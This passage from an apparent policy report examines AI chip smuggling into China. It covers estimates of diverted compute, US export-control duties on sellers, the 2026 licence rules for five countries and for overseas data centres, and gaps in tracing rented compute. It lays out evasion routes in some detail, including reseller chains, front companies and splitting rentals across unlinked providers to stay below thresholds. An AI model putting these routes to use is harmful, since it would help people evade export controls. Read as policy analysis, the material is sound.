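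A detection rate for schemes may also be wrong for chips, since large schemes are probably easier to notice. In the hand calculation, a 25% rate implies about 459,000 undetected H100-equivalents, more than three times the amount alleged in the entire Super Micro case. If investigators have noticed half of all diverted compute, the total, including what they noticed, is 306,000.

Cases that have surfaced since April support the assumption that the list was incomplete. For example, it omits Greg Lui's alleged $300 million of exports, at least some of which date from 2024. At the price in one of his alleged orders, that sum would buy about 8,600 H100s. Adding them to the 660,000 would be a mistake, because that estimate already includes an allowance for undiscovered cases. A new case should raise both the known count and the assumed detection rate.

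The allegations are mostly unproven. No court has established how many of the Super Micro servers reached China, or whether any of Megaspeed's missing chips did. Epoch AI says the true total almost certainly exceeds 300,000. This seems slightly too confident, because its own interval leaves about a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000.

The two counts also share some sources. Five cases appear in both, but they involve only about 9,000 chips. In one, which The Information described, an appliance company in eastern China used a Malaysian broker to order 300 servers with eight H100s each for $120 million. A larger overlap is possible because the $1 billion of sales in the Financial Times investigation may include many of the Super Micro servers. Epoch AI averages the two counts, so the overlap doesn't count any chips twice in the final figure. But it makes the agreement between the counts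 weaker evidence that they are right, and the combined interval may be too narrow.

The estimate excludes rented compute, which ChinaTalk puts at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents. That is more than any of the three medians for smuggling, so Chinese companies would still have a large foreign supply even if smuggling ended.

### Nvidia's reply and the newer figures

Nvidia says smuggling is insignificant. After a security firm found 32 Nvidia B300 chips in China Telecom's network, an Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that diversion came to "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases" (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). The spokesperson called this "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's domestic compute.

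The first claim could be true without contradicting Epoch AI. Nvidia says that tens of millions of its GPUs are in service in approved countries. Half a percent of 20 million is 100,000 chips, which is more than the roughly 80,000 in the Super Micro allegation. But court cases include only what prosecutors have found, and a small share of Nvidia's sales can be a large share of China's supply. The comparison with domestic compute is harder to defend, because the alleged cases alone equal about a quarter of the 1.16 million H100-equivalents that China had from lawful imports and its own production at the end of 2025.

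In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the possibility of smuggling Blackwell systems by pointing out that they weigh nearly two tons (Thomas, *Jensen Huang Said Nvidia's Blackwell Racks Were Too Big to Smuggle*). On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He attributed the diversion to "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). In his written evidence, he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Huang's testimony is evidence that smuggling happens, but it doesn't establish how much.

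Some newer estimates are much higher than Epoch AI's. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis said that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, but it did not publish a chip count. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* divides that power by the rating of a single chip and gets 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. If the 1.5 gigawatts also covers servers and cooling, at 1 to 2 kilowatts per chip, the range is 750,000 to 1.5 million chips. Even 750,000 B200s would equal nearly 1.9 million H100s, above the top of Epoch AI's interval, while 750,000 H100s would be close to its median. SemiAnalysis bases its figure on chip production and destinations, so the figure could be a useful independent check if the firm published the chip models and dates.

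Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* attributes to Epoch AI an estimate of about two million smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. The April report has a median of 466,000 and an upper bound of about 1.1 million, so the difference needs explaining before anyone treats the higher figure as an update. The article also reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs of training on Blackwell chips in models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those signs cannot show whether the chips were in China or in a rented data centre abroad.

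## What must sellers find out about their buyers?

US export rules do not generally require a seller to verify what its buyer says. BIS guidance in the EAR, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, lets a seller rely on the customer's statements and repeat them in the export papers unless something about the order looks suspicious.

If there is a red flag, the seller has to ask about the goods' use, user or destination and then reassess everything it has learned. The sale can go ahead if there is a good explanation. Otherwise, the seller should either refuse the order or send the facts to BIS, normally in a licence application, and wait for a reply.

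The supplement lists 29 red flags for goods of all kinds. Some are general, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, or a freight forwarder named as the final destination. Others are more relevant to the chip trade. One is a new customer that shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List, which might have led a seller to look harder at Nettrix. Another is an order where the seller cannot tell who will finally own or use the goods. BIS considers this a particular concern for advanced computing items, because their sellers would normally know. The 29th flag, about listed owners, is on hold with the affiliates rule until 10 January 2027.

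A seller also may not deliberately keep itself ignorant, for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from mentioning where the goods are going. BIS calls this self-blinding. It does not protect the company and usually counts against it when BIS sets a penalty. An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, so a company may be liable because of what its salespeople knew, even if they deceived its compliance team.

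### Knowledge, wilfulness and penalties

What the seller knew affects whether it broke the rules and how severely the authorities can punish it. BIS can impose a civil penalty for shipping without a required licence even if the seller made an honest mistake. But many rules about end users and end uses apply only if the seller had "knowledge". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the EAR's definition includes awareness of a high probability. A seller who believes that a buyer is very probably a front company therefore has knowledge, even if nobody has confirmed it.

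According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026), BIS handles civil enforcement, while the Justice Department takes criminal cases, which involve evidence of "willful or knowing misconduct". Wilful generally means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful, so messages about deceiving auditors are very important in the Super Micro case. A suspicious growth plan might support a civil case against a careless seller, but it would rarely show that anyone intended to break the law.

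The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 set the maximum criminal penalty at 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation. It set the maximum civil fine at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Companies can also face probation, outside reporting and audits. Actual penalties vary widely. In July 2025 a US supplier of chip-design software accepted a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures over exports to a listed Chinese company. In January 2026 a European company settled for $1.5 million after its Chinese subsidiary transferred chipmaking items to a listed factory without a licence.

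### Why liability fades with each resale

Suppose a US server builder sells to an established distributor in Singapore. The distributor sells to an ordinary reseller in Kuala Lumpur, which sells to a front company. Each seller answers for what it knew at the time of its own sale. The front company lies only to the reseller. The server builder and the distributor can each rely on what their own customer says, unless they learn of something suspicious.

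The EAR still apply to the reseller when it operates outside the United States, as the European settlement shows. But its records and staff are abroad, and it may have few assets that US authorities can reach. The seller that BIS can most easily punish is often the one that knew least about the final buyer. Nvidia, which sold the chips to the server builder, is one more sale removed from that buyer.

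Two of the red flags limit this effect. A server builder that sells AI chips to a distributor without knowing who the end user is may already have a question to resolve. It may also learn more when a customer asks for repairs or upgrades. If it has reason to think the servers arrived without a required licence, it has to resolve that doubt before doing the work, because the service itself could break the rules.

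### The May 2025 guidance

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applies these general principles to AI chips. It adds eleven red flags and seven due-diligence actions, mainly for new customers. Grouped by what they test, they are:

| What they test | Red flags | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and history | Customer received no AI chips before October 2022, or far more since then; it has little online presence, or its English and other websites differ suspiciously | Check the date of incorporation; get an end-user certificate that names all parties |
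| Ownership and users | Seller cannot find out where the customer or its ultimate parent has its head office; a cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China | Check whether any party has a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country |
| Address | Home address, with too many chips for personal use; unknown installation site; same or similar address to a listed party; virtual office, law office or shipping company; address in a country that needs a licence | No separate action |
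| Line of business | Recipient is a forwarder, mail centre, bank or similar company with no obvious need for the chips | Check that the customer's business fits the order |
| Power and space | Data centre cannot confirm that it has enough electricity, cooling or room | Get written confirmation from the data centre; look harder at sites of 10 megawatts or more |

The seventh action is to warn customers that the EAR apply and that moving the chips to certain countries would need a licence.

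Some red flags are more informative than others. Nearly every growing AI company would trigger one of the two purchasing-history flags, because it either bought no advanced chips before October 2022 or has bought many more since. These flags are weak evidence on their own but become more useful in combination with others. Morrison Foerster report that ALX Solutions was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips it sold, and that it named freight forwarders as the final recipients. Janford Realtor, the fake property company in the Florida case, would have failed the line-of-business test.

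At 1 to 2 kilowatts per GPU, a 10-megawatt site could run 5,000 to 10,000 GPUs. This power test is harder to fake if an independent landlord provides the confirmation. If the buyer owns the data centre, a written confirmation is just another statement from the buyer, so BIS recommends site visits or independent auditors as good practice.

Neither list includes payments, although investigators got evidence from them in the ALX case. Morrison Foerster lists a mismatch between payer and recipient as a warning sign for banks, but a seller can also check for one by comparing the account that paid its invoice with the name on the order.

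Most of the guidance is advice. Companies "should" take the seven actions, and BIS encourages them to consider requesting a longer list of information. That list includes a new customer's business licence, the installation address, a promise to pass the EAR's requirements on to later buyers and, if the customer plans to resell the chips, the next customer's name and address. Collecting all this would give a seller a much better record of where its chips went, but a seller does not break the law by failing to ask for it.

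Only the licence requirements and the ban on going ahead with knowledge of a violation are binding. The advice still has some legal force, because a seller that ignores several published red flags will find it harder to argue that it had no reason to suspect anything if the chips end up in China. Morrison Foerster says that no single measure is always enough, and that leaving one out need not make a company's compliance programme inadequate.

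### Licences for chips going to China

Sellers face more specific conditions if they want to ship chips such as the H200 to China itself. For case-by-case review under the January 2026 policy, an application has to meet conditions on supply, performance and the recipient:

- Making chips for China must not divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for US users. According to Pillsbury, total shipments of a product to China and Macau also cannot exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.
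- An independent laboratory in the United States has to verify the chip's performance. No company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country may control the laboratory, which can test a sample that it chooses from each batch.
- The recipient has to show that its site is secure and that it checks its own customers well enough to prevent unauthorised remote access.

The chips must also enter the United States before they go to China, and the importer pays a 25% tariff on them, as Gibson Dunn's *The Trump Administration's New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026) explains.

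Testing could reveal a more powerful chip under an H200 label, but it cannot show who will use the chip. BIS learns the recipient's name before the chips leave, but relies largely on the recipient's own procedures to check who will use them. There is little evidence of how well the conditions work, because Nvidia had not yet earned anything from its H200 licences when it reported on the April quarter.

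### The five-country licence

The November 2026 rule applies to many more sellers. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes these countries in the Federal Register as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and allows the Commerce Secretary to add others. The requirement depends on the destination, whatever the chips are for, so a seller who ships to Malaysia without a licence can be in breach even if it trusted its customer.

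The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a reseller in Kuala Lumpur needs a licence to sell to a company in Johor. If small foreign resellers do apply for licences, BIS should see every buyer in the chain, and less information should be lost at each resale.

BIS decides applications case by case. According to National Law Review, the criteria are the effect on US national security and foreign policy, the strength of the country's own export controls, and the country's cooperation with BIS on enforcement. An honest Malaysian buyer could therefore have a weaker application because of its government's record. Goods already on their way when BIS published the rule can still be delivered under the old terms if they arrive within 30 days, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

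This part of the rule requires no licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Instead, the supplier reports the transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. National Law Review says that each report must give the parties and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the destination, the product, its export classification and TPP (the EAR's measure of computing power), the quantity and the date.

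That list does not include serial numbers. BIS could learn from the reports how many chips a US company claims to have in Malaysia, but an inspector would need other records to confirm that the machines on site were the ones reported. BIS also receives each report after the transaction, when the chips may already have left.

The exclusion assumes that US companies present less risk. That is probably true on average, but Hao Global was a shell company in Houston. A similar company with a US owner on paper could apparently have servers delivered to Malaysia without a licence if the supplier filed its reports and knew of no Chinese buyer. If the company had a Chinese parent, the separate head-office test would still require a licence.

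### One order before and after November 2026

Rimba Compute is a hypothetical Malaysian cloud company founded in March 2026. It orders 100 servers from a US server builder, each with eight B200 chips. At an assumed $400,000 per server, the order costs $40 million. A Malaysian businesswoman owns all of Rimba's shares. The company has a one-page website and has leased space in a data centre that opens in two months.

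Before 19 November, Malaysia as a destination did not require a licence, although the head-office test already applied. The seller's duties would have changed as follows:

| Question | Delivery in October 2026 | Delivery in February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Does Malaysia as a destination require a licence? | No | Yes, because neither Rimba nor a parent has its head office in the United States |
| What if Rimba's ultimate parent were Chinese? | Licence required | Licence required, with a presumption of refusal |
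| Who judges the answers to red flags? | The seller | The seller, then BIS |
| What about Rimba's own customers? | BIS recommends asking whether any are headquartered in China | Seller must obtain information about Rimba's customer checks; an unresolved refusal creates a presumption of knowledge |
| Can Rimba resell ten servers to another Malaysian company? | Yes, without a licence if nothing points to a prohibited user | Only with a licence, unless the US exclusion applies |

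In October, the seller would have noticed that Rimba was new and had no history with AI chips. It should have asked who was financing the order and whether the data centre could supply about 0.8 to 1.6 megawatts. If the landlord and the bank confirmed what Rimba said, the seller could have shipped the servers without asking BIS. In February, BIS will see the buyer's name and supporting documents before the servers ship, and can refuse. The row about Rimba's own customers comes from the rule's data-centre controls.

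Suppose that a Chinese firm is secretly paying for the servers. The businesswoman is independent, so there is no Chinese parent to find. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says that the 2023 control has always covered sales in which a Chinese company is the indirect purchaser. On that reading, the October sale needed a licence too. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals "contestable". In either month, the seller would have to know about the hidden buyer or have strong reason to suspect one. The new licence gives BIS a chance to notice what the seller missed, but the same false documents may mislead them both.

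If a Texas company owned Rimba instead, the February order would not need a five-country licence, and the supplier would report it by the first business day of March.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection is cost. Holland & Knight describe a "significant new compliance burden" for companies throughout the supply chain. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) repeats BIS's standard estimate of 29.7 minutes for its electronic application form. That can hardly include tracing a buyer's owners and confirming its electricity supply. But even several weeks of research would be a small expense for a $40 million order. The objection is stronger for a Malaysian reseller with one server to sell, since the licence requirement does not depend on the size of the order. Delays could also cost honest buyers more than the paperwork.

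Partner countries may object to the policy itself. US allies and the chip industry protested against the AI Diffusion Rule before BIS abandoned it in May 2025. The new rule singles out fewer countries, but those that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. Governments may resent that threat, and BIS needs their help to inspect buildings and obtain records.

The reply is that voluntary cooperation had left large gaps. Singapore, for example, does not enforce unilateral US export controls. Linking licences to enforcement gives governments a reason to improve their controls, and some governments may want better information anyway. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those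 records could help a seller or BIS if Malaysia shares them.

BIS may also be too small to handle applications for five more countries on top of China licences, monthly reports and investigations. Congress raised its budget by 23% for fiscal 2026 and set aside several million dollars for semiconductor enforcement, which Morrison Foerster considers a real increase in capacity. But Congress approved the money before the November rule added to the workload. Requiring licences may save some investigative work, but only if officials have time to check the documents against outside evidence. Refusing a doubtful order is easier than finding the servers afterwards.

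The hardest problem is that a seller earns money by completing a sale, and each additional question might produce an answer that prevents it. Suppose the server builder makes a 10% profit on Rimba's order, or $4 million. If a sale like this carries a 5% chance of a penalty, the penalty has to exceed $80 million to make such sales unprofitable on average. The civil maximum, twice the transaction's value, is exactly $80 million. At a 25% chance, anything above $16 million would be enough. The percentages are assumptions, but they show why the likelihood of enforcement matters as much as the size of the fine.

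Sellers do have other reasons for caution, including prison for individuals, the loss of export rights and damage to their reputation. Nvidia's inability to verify a Thai buyer helped to stop a $170 million order in 2024, so commercial pressure does not always outweigh caution. Sellers also gain less from ignorance under the November rule, because a data centre's refusal to answer now counts against them. Competition still weakens these incentives, since a careful seller can lose an order to one that asks fewer questions. The five-country licence should reduce that disadvantage, because both sellers now need BIS's approval.

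## Who is behind rented compute?

Sellers mostly check the company that takes delivery. If that company is a cloud provider, it keeps the chips and sells time on them, so the sale documents may never name the users, who can change from hour to hour. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent more compute abroad than smugglers bring into China, so tracing that stops at the data centre misses a great deal.

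### Who holds which records

Suppose Rimba Compute, the hypothetical Malaysian cloud company, has received its 100 servers with 800 B200 chips and installed them in a leased building. It rents some of them to a reseller in Singapore, which sells smaller blocks under its own brand. One of the reseller's customers is a software company in Dubai that is secretly buying for an AI developer in Shanghai.

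| Layer | Identity | Payment | Usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord of the data centre | Rimba | Rent and electricity bills | Total power drawn |
| Cloud provider (Rimba) | The reseller | The reseller's payments | Which chips ran, when and how hard; often the internet addresses that connected |
| Reseller | The Dubai company | The Dubai company's bank transfers or card | Bookings, and perhaps logins |
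| Dubai company | The Shanghai developer | Money from Shanghai | What the chips were used for |

Rimba has the best measurements of use but would normally record all of it under the reseller's name. The money from Shanghai is the clearest evidence of the real customer, but only the Dubai company, the developer and their banks have a record of it. Internet addresses could expose the developer if its engineers connect directly from China, but they can avoid this by routing the connection through another country.

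Resellers also serve ordinary purposes, such as providing local billing and support for customers too small to deal with a large provider. A reseller in the chain is therefore a reason to ask for more information, but only weak evidence of concealment.

### The licence requirement for data centres

Since 19 November 2026, a new section of the EAR, § 744.24, has required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to certain data centres outside the United States. The requirement applies if the sender knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for restricted companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its head office in China, Macau or any of about 20 other places under a US arms embargo.

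BIS decides these applications case by case. Direct sales to Chinese companies mostly face a presumption of denial, as Katten points out, so on paper a Chinese company has a better chance of renting powerful chips than of buying them.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Because a digital link is enough, an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's work over several connected buildings. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest, which might keep some sites out of the total.

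Access can be direct or indirect, so in the example the Shanghai developer's use counts even though Rimba's contract is with a reseller. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says in the rule's preamble that the requirement also applies if an unrestricted customer uses the compute to train AI models for a restricted company, helps to train them, or provides models to one. On a literal reading, a data centre could fall under the rule if a European AI developer rents a large cluster there and sells its model to a Chinese company.

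The licence requirement can also arise after delivery. If a data centre starts providing compute above the threshold to a restricted company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, and whoever has the chips needs a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that this includes a holder who had no part in the original shipment. Suppliers that ship without a licence must now warn recipients in writing about this duty.

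Data centres that were already serving restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) stresses that applying by then is not enough. The deadline covers data centres providing a "significant volume" of compute. The rule does not define that term, but WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12,000,000 threshold. A data centre that carries on without a licence may "face future export restrictions".

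The main exception is for "commercial recommender systems" that only rank, filter or suggest products or content. An online shop's product suggestions would qualify, but a system that also generates text or images would not. The supplier has to report the customer, the amount of compute and its own checks to BIS. Katten warns that the preamble seems to contradict the exception by saying that operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days. The exception would also be hard to enforce, because the same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a language model.

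According to National Law Review, § 744.24 does not cover compute rented from data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company could apparently rent 1,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the rule. The rule does cover foreign data centres run by US companies.

### The threshold in chips

National Law Review has converted the threshold into hardware:

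| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia rack with 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This is a low threshold for a data centre. At the 1 to 2 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, 758 H100s need about 0.8 to 1.5 megawatts, whereas BIS's 2025 guidance told sellers to check sites of 10 megawatts or more more carefully. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice this threshold. Rimba's 800 B200s total 28,800,000 TPP, so Rimba would cross the threshold by renting 42 of its 100 servers to restricted companies.

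The threshold is also a fixed amount of computing power, so it takes fewer chips to reach it as chips get faster. A customer who replaces 700 H100s with 700 B200s increases their total from 11.1 million TPP to 25.2 million.

### Adding up one customer's use

Suppose that the Shanghai developer gets its compute from an operator with two linked sites, in three separate deals:

| Deal | Chips | TPP |
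|---|---|---|
| Its Singapore subsidiary rents directly at site 1 | 300 H100s | 4,749,600 |
| The Dubai company rents at site 1 through a reseller | 250 H100s | 3,958,000 |
| Another reseller supplies it from site 2 | 100 B200s | 3,600,000 |
| Total | | 12,307,600 |

Together the deals exceed the threshold, though none comes near it alone. An operator that adds up use by the name on each contract will see three unrelated customers. To count their use together, it needs to know that the subsidiary has a Chinese parent and that both resellers' customers lead back to the same company. Katten recommends tracking the compute allocated to each customer group across linked sites, which only works once the operator knows who belongs to the group.

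The result also depends on whether the two sites are linked. If they aren't, site 1 provides 8.7 million TPP and site 2 provides 3.6 million, and neither needs a licence for this customer. The developer could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated operators, 33 million TPP in all, and stay below the threshold at each. If the developer then connected the three sites to train one model, BIS might argue that they had become linked.

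The rule also leaves unclear whether an operator must add together the computing power of different restricted customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Four unrelated Chinese companies with 200 H100s each would have 3.2 million TPP apiece but 12.7 million in total. The threshold refers to access for "companies", in the plural, so a cautious operator would count their computing power together.

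### When a data centre will not share its customer checks

Under a note to § 744.24, suppliers are to obtain enough information about a foreign data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to show it to BIS. The checks must cover whether people or companies in the restricted countries own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. This is broader than the head-office test, because a Chinese investor might control a customer without being its parent.

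If Rimba wants 50 more servers but won't describe its checks, that refusal is a red flag for the server builder. BIS then presumes that the builder has knowledge of a prohibited use unless the builder resolves the red flag before going ahead. The builder might do this with evidence from elsewhere, such as contracts that account for all of Rimba's capacity.

The presumption gives a supplier leverage only while the data centre wants something from that supplier. Once Rimba has all the servers it needs, it can ignore its old suppliers, although it would still need a licence itself if its customers changed. Rimba could also answer truthfully but reveal very little, because its direct customer is a Singaporean reseller. If that reseller has Singaporean owners, checking its ownership will show no link to China.

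Operators therefore need information from companies with which they have no contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators may have to amend their agreements with customers, and that those customers may have to amend agreements with their own customers. Katten recommends contract terms that ban restricted use and resale and give the operator rights to audit, suspend and terminate. With such terms, Rimba could demand the reseller's customer list, but it would then have to investigate the Dubai company as well.

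### What usage records can show

TPP measures how fast a set of chips can work, not how much work they do. No minimum rental period appears in the accounts of § 744.24, so a restricted company would apparently exceed the threshold by renting 800 H100s for a week but not by renting 700 for a year, which provides about 46 times as many chip-days.

Compute accounting estimates the work itself from a provider's records:

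*total operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time*

Peak speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the share of that maximum it achieves. An H100's TPP of 15,832 divided by 16 bits gives a peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a customer runs 758 H100s for 90 days at an assumed 40% utilisation, the total is:

758 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

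President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. At the same rate, these chips would take more than ten years to perform that many operations. The new rule's threshold is therefore low enough to include customers who could not train a model of that size in a practical amount of time, but could train smaller ones or serve existing models to many users.

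A provider that knows only the number of chips and the rental period can calculate an upper limit on the computation used by assuming 100% utilisation. With better records, it can also look for usage patterns. Hundreds of chips running together at a steady, high load for weeks suggest a training run, whereas a load that rises and falls with the working day looks more like a service with human users. Neither pattern identifies the customer, and a provider that rents out whole machines may see little of what happens on them.

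The method fails if providers do not share data. Suppose the Shanghai developer spreads the same work evenly over three unrelated providers, under three names. Each provider records about 7.8 × 10²³ operations by a medium-sized customer. To find the true total, somebody would need all three sets of records and evidence that the three names belong to one company. A single training run is awkward to split this way because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but separate experiments or services are easy to split.

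Auditors could examine the capacity that cloud providers supply to customers. Avellar and Grunewald rate such audits as "medium" in effectiveness and "relatively invasive". Nobody yet uses them to verify compliance with export controls. An auditor who visited all three providers could compare their records without the providers having to share them with one another, but would still have to find out who was behind each name.

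### Privacy and commercial objections

Usage records can reveal a company's plans, such as that it has begun training a large model. Customers may also object to a foreign supplier or the US government learning who they are. Local privacy law or a data centre's own contracts may prevent it from passing on customers' names, and § 744.24 treats being unable to answer the same as refusing.

The threshold protects small customers less than it appears to, because a provider has to question many of them to find out whether several small accounts belong to one large customer. Customers would lose less privacy if providers reported only identities and totals, since neither requires reading a customer's data or code.

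Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises companies to assess possible service interruptions and lost revenue, and says the new definition of linked data centres may be technically hard to apply. The burden is probably heaviest for providers with many resellers. Katten is less concerned about data centres in allied countries, which can keep buying US chips for ordinary customers. China's government objects to the policy and says it goes against the consensus between the two countries' leaders, according to *Commerce Curbs Chips Access After Nvidia CEO Resigns* (Moroses, 2026).

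### Earlier plans to identify cloud customers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a fuller scheme in 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Under the scheme, which borrows from banking, providers would verify the identity of customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, keep records and report high-risk customers to the US government. The threshold would change over time so that the scheme covered the most advanced AI development but didn't affect most customers. Egan and Heim argued that controlling rented compute can be more precise than controlling chip sales, because a provider can limit the amount or cut off access at any time.

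The US government never adopted the whole scheme, but BIS proposed a rule with similar elements in January 2024. It concerned "infrastructure as a service", which Stankey, Halm and colleagues, lawyers writing on a New York University blog, describe as remote access to servers, storage and networking. US providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify their customers' identities. The minimum records, as listed in Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024), were:

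- name and address
- means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the internet addresses used to access or manage the account

Providers and resellers would also have had to report any foreign customer whose use could result in the training of a large AI model. The proposal dealt with resellers more directly than § 744.24 does. A US provider would have had to certify its foreign resellers' identification programmes every year, investigate failures and, where appropriate, stop doing business with the reseller. If Rimba had been a US company, it would have been responsible for making sure the Singaporean reseller checked the Dubai company.

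The comment period ended in April 2024, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, one of the orders behind the proposal. The proposal would have covered US providers, including their data centres in the United States, but not foreign providers such as Rimba. Section 744.24, by contrast, covers foreign data centres but not those in the United States.

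Congress has considered giving BIS explicit power over remote access. The House passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a new version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), and the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. It had not become law when BIS issued its November rule, and it will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

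The bill would let BIS require licences when a foreign person uses a controlled item remotely over a network, if that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It would also apply to items inside the United States. It would not set a threshold or require any particular customer check, so BIS would still have to write those rules.

### Does BIS have the authority?

The stalled bill raises doubts about whether BIS already has authority over rented compute. In a 2009 opinion, BIS advised that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship any goods, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale notes that BIS itself supported the bill, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for such access.

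BIS can answer that § 744.24 formally controls shipments and transfers of hardware, which BIS clearly has the power to regulate, and that export rules often depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. The EAR also define a transfer within a country to include a change of end use. This argument seems strong for new shipments. It is weaker for a data centre that bought its chips lawfully years ago and has only signed a new customer, because requiring a licence then comes close to licensing the service.

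### Rentals made before November 2026

BIS also says that some earlier rentals were already illegal. The head-office test of October 2023 applies to advanced chips that are "for an entity" with a Chinese head office or parent. In the November preamble, BIS says those words have always covered both indirect purchases by such a company and chips in a data centre where it is the main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power.

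The 50% test can apply to much smaller rentals than § 744.24 does. In a data centre with 20 servers of eight B200s each, a Chinese company that rents 11 servers has 55% of the capacity but only about 3.2 million TPP.

But much of what BIS said earlier suggests that it had not banned China from renting compute. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) quotes the October 2023 rule, in which BIS was "concerned" that China might use rented compute to undermine the controls and was still considering "a regulatory response". It would be odd to write that in a rule that banned such rentals. In May 2025 BIS warned that providing chips or services for training Chinese companies' AI models could be a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports. It did not announce a general ban.

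BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated the head-office test but told genuine data-centre operators that, "until further notice", they need not stop using their chips because of it. An operator could reasonably have taken this as permission to carry on, although the guidance applied only to those whose activities were otherwise lawful.

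BIS's reading is most convincing where a Chinese company paid for the hardware and someone else took delivery, because the chips are then "for" the Chinese company in the ordinary sense. It is harder to defend for a data centre whose largest tenant merely happened to be Chinese, particularly because the 50% figure seems to have appeared only in November 2026.

INF Tech's use of 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, which lawyers considered legal at the time, is one arrangement that might be affected. If the chips are B200s, they total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the new threshold. If INF Tech was also the data centre's main user, and the seller knew who the chips were for, then under BIS's reading the sale needed a licence from the start.

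BIS says companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". Disclosure gives BIS evidence for a claim the company might prefer to contest, which is presumably why Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer first.

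## How do chip factories check who is behind a design?

A customer can also hide its identity before a chip is made. If a design company orders chips while secretly working for someone else, the foundry can make them as ordered and deliver them to the right address, but its records will name the wrong company from the start. National Law Review lists production at foreign foundries, renting and diversion as the three ways Chinese companies can get computing power from chips they cannot lawfully buy.

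### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

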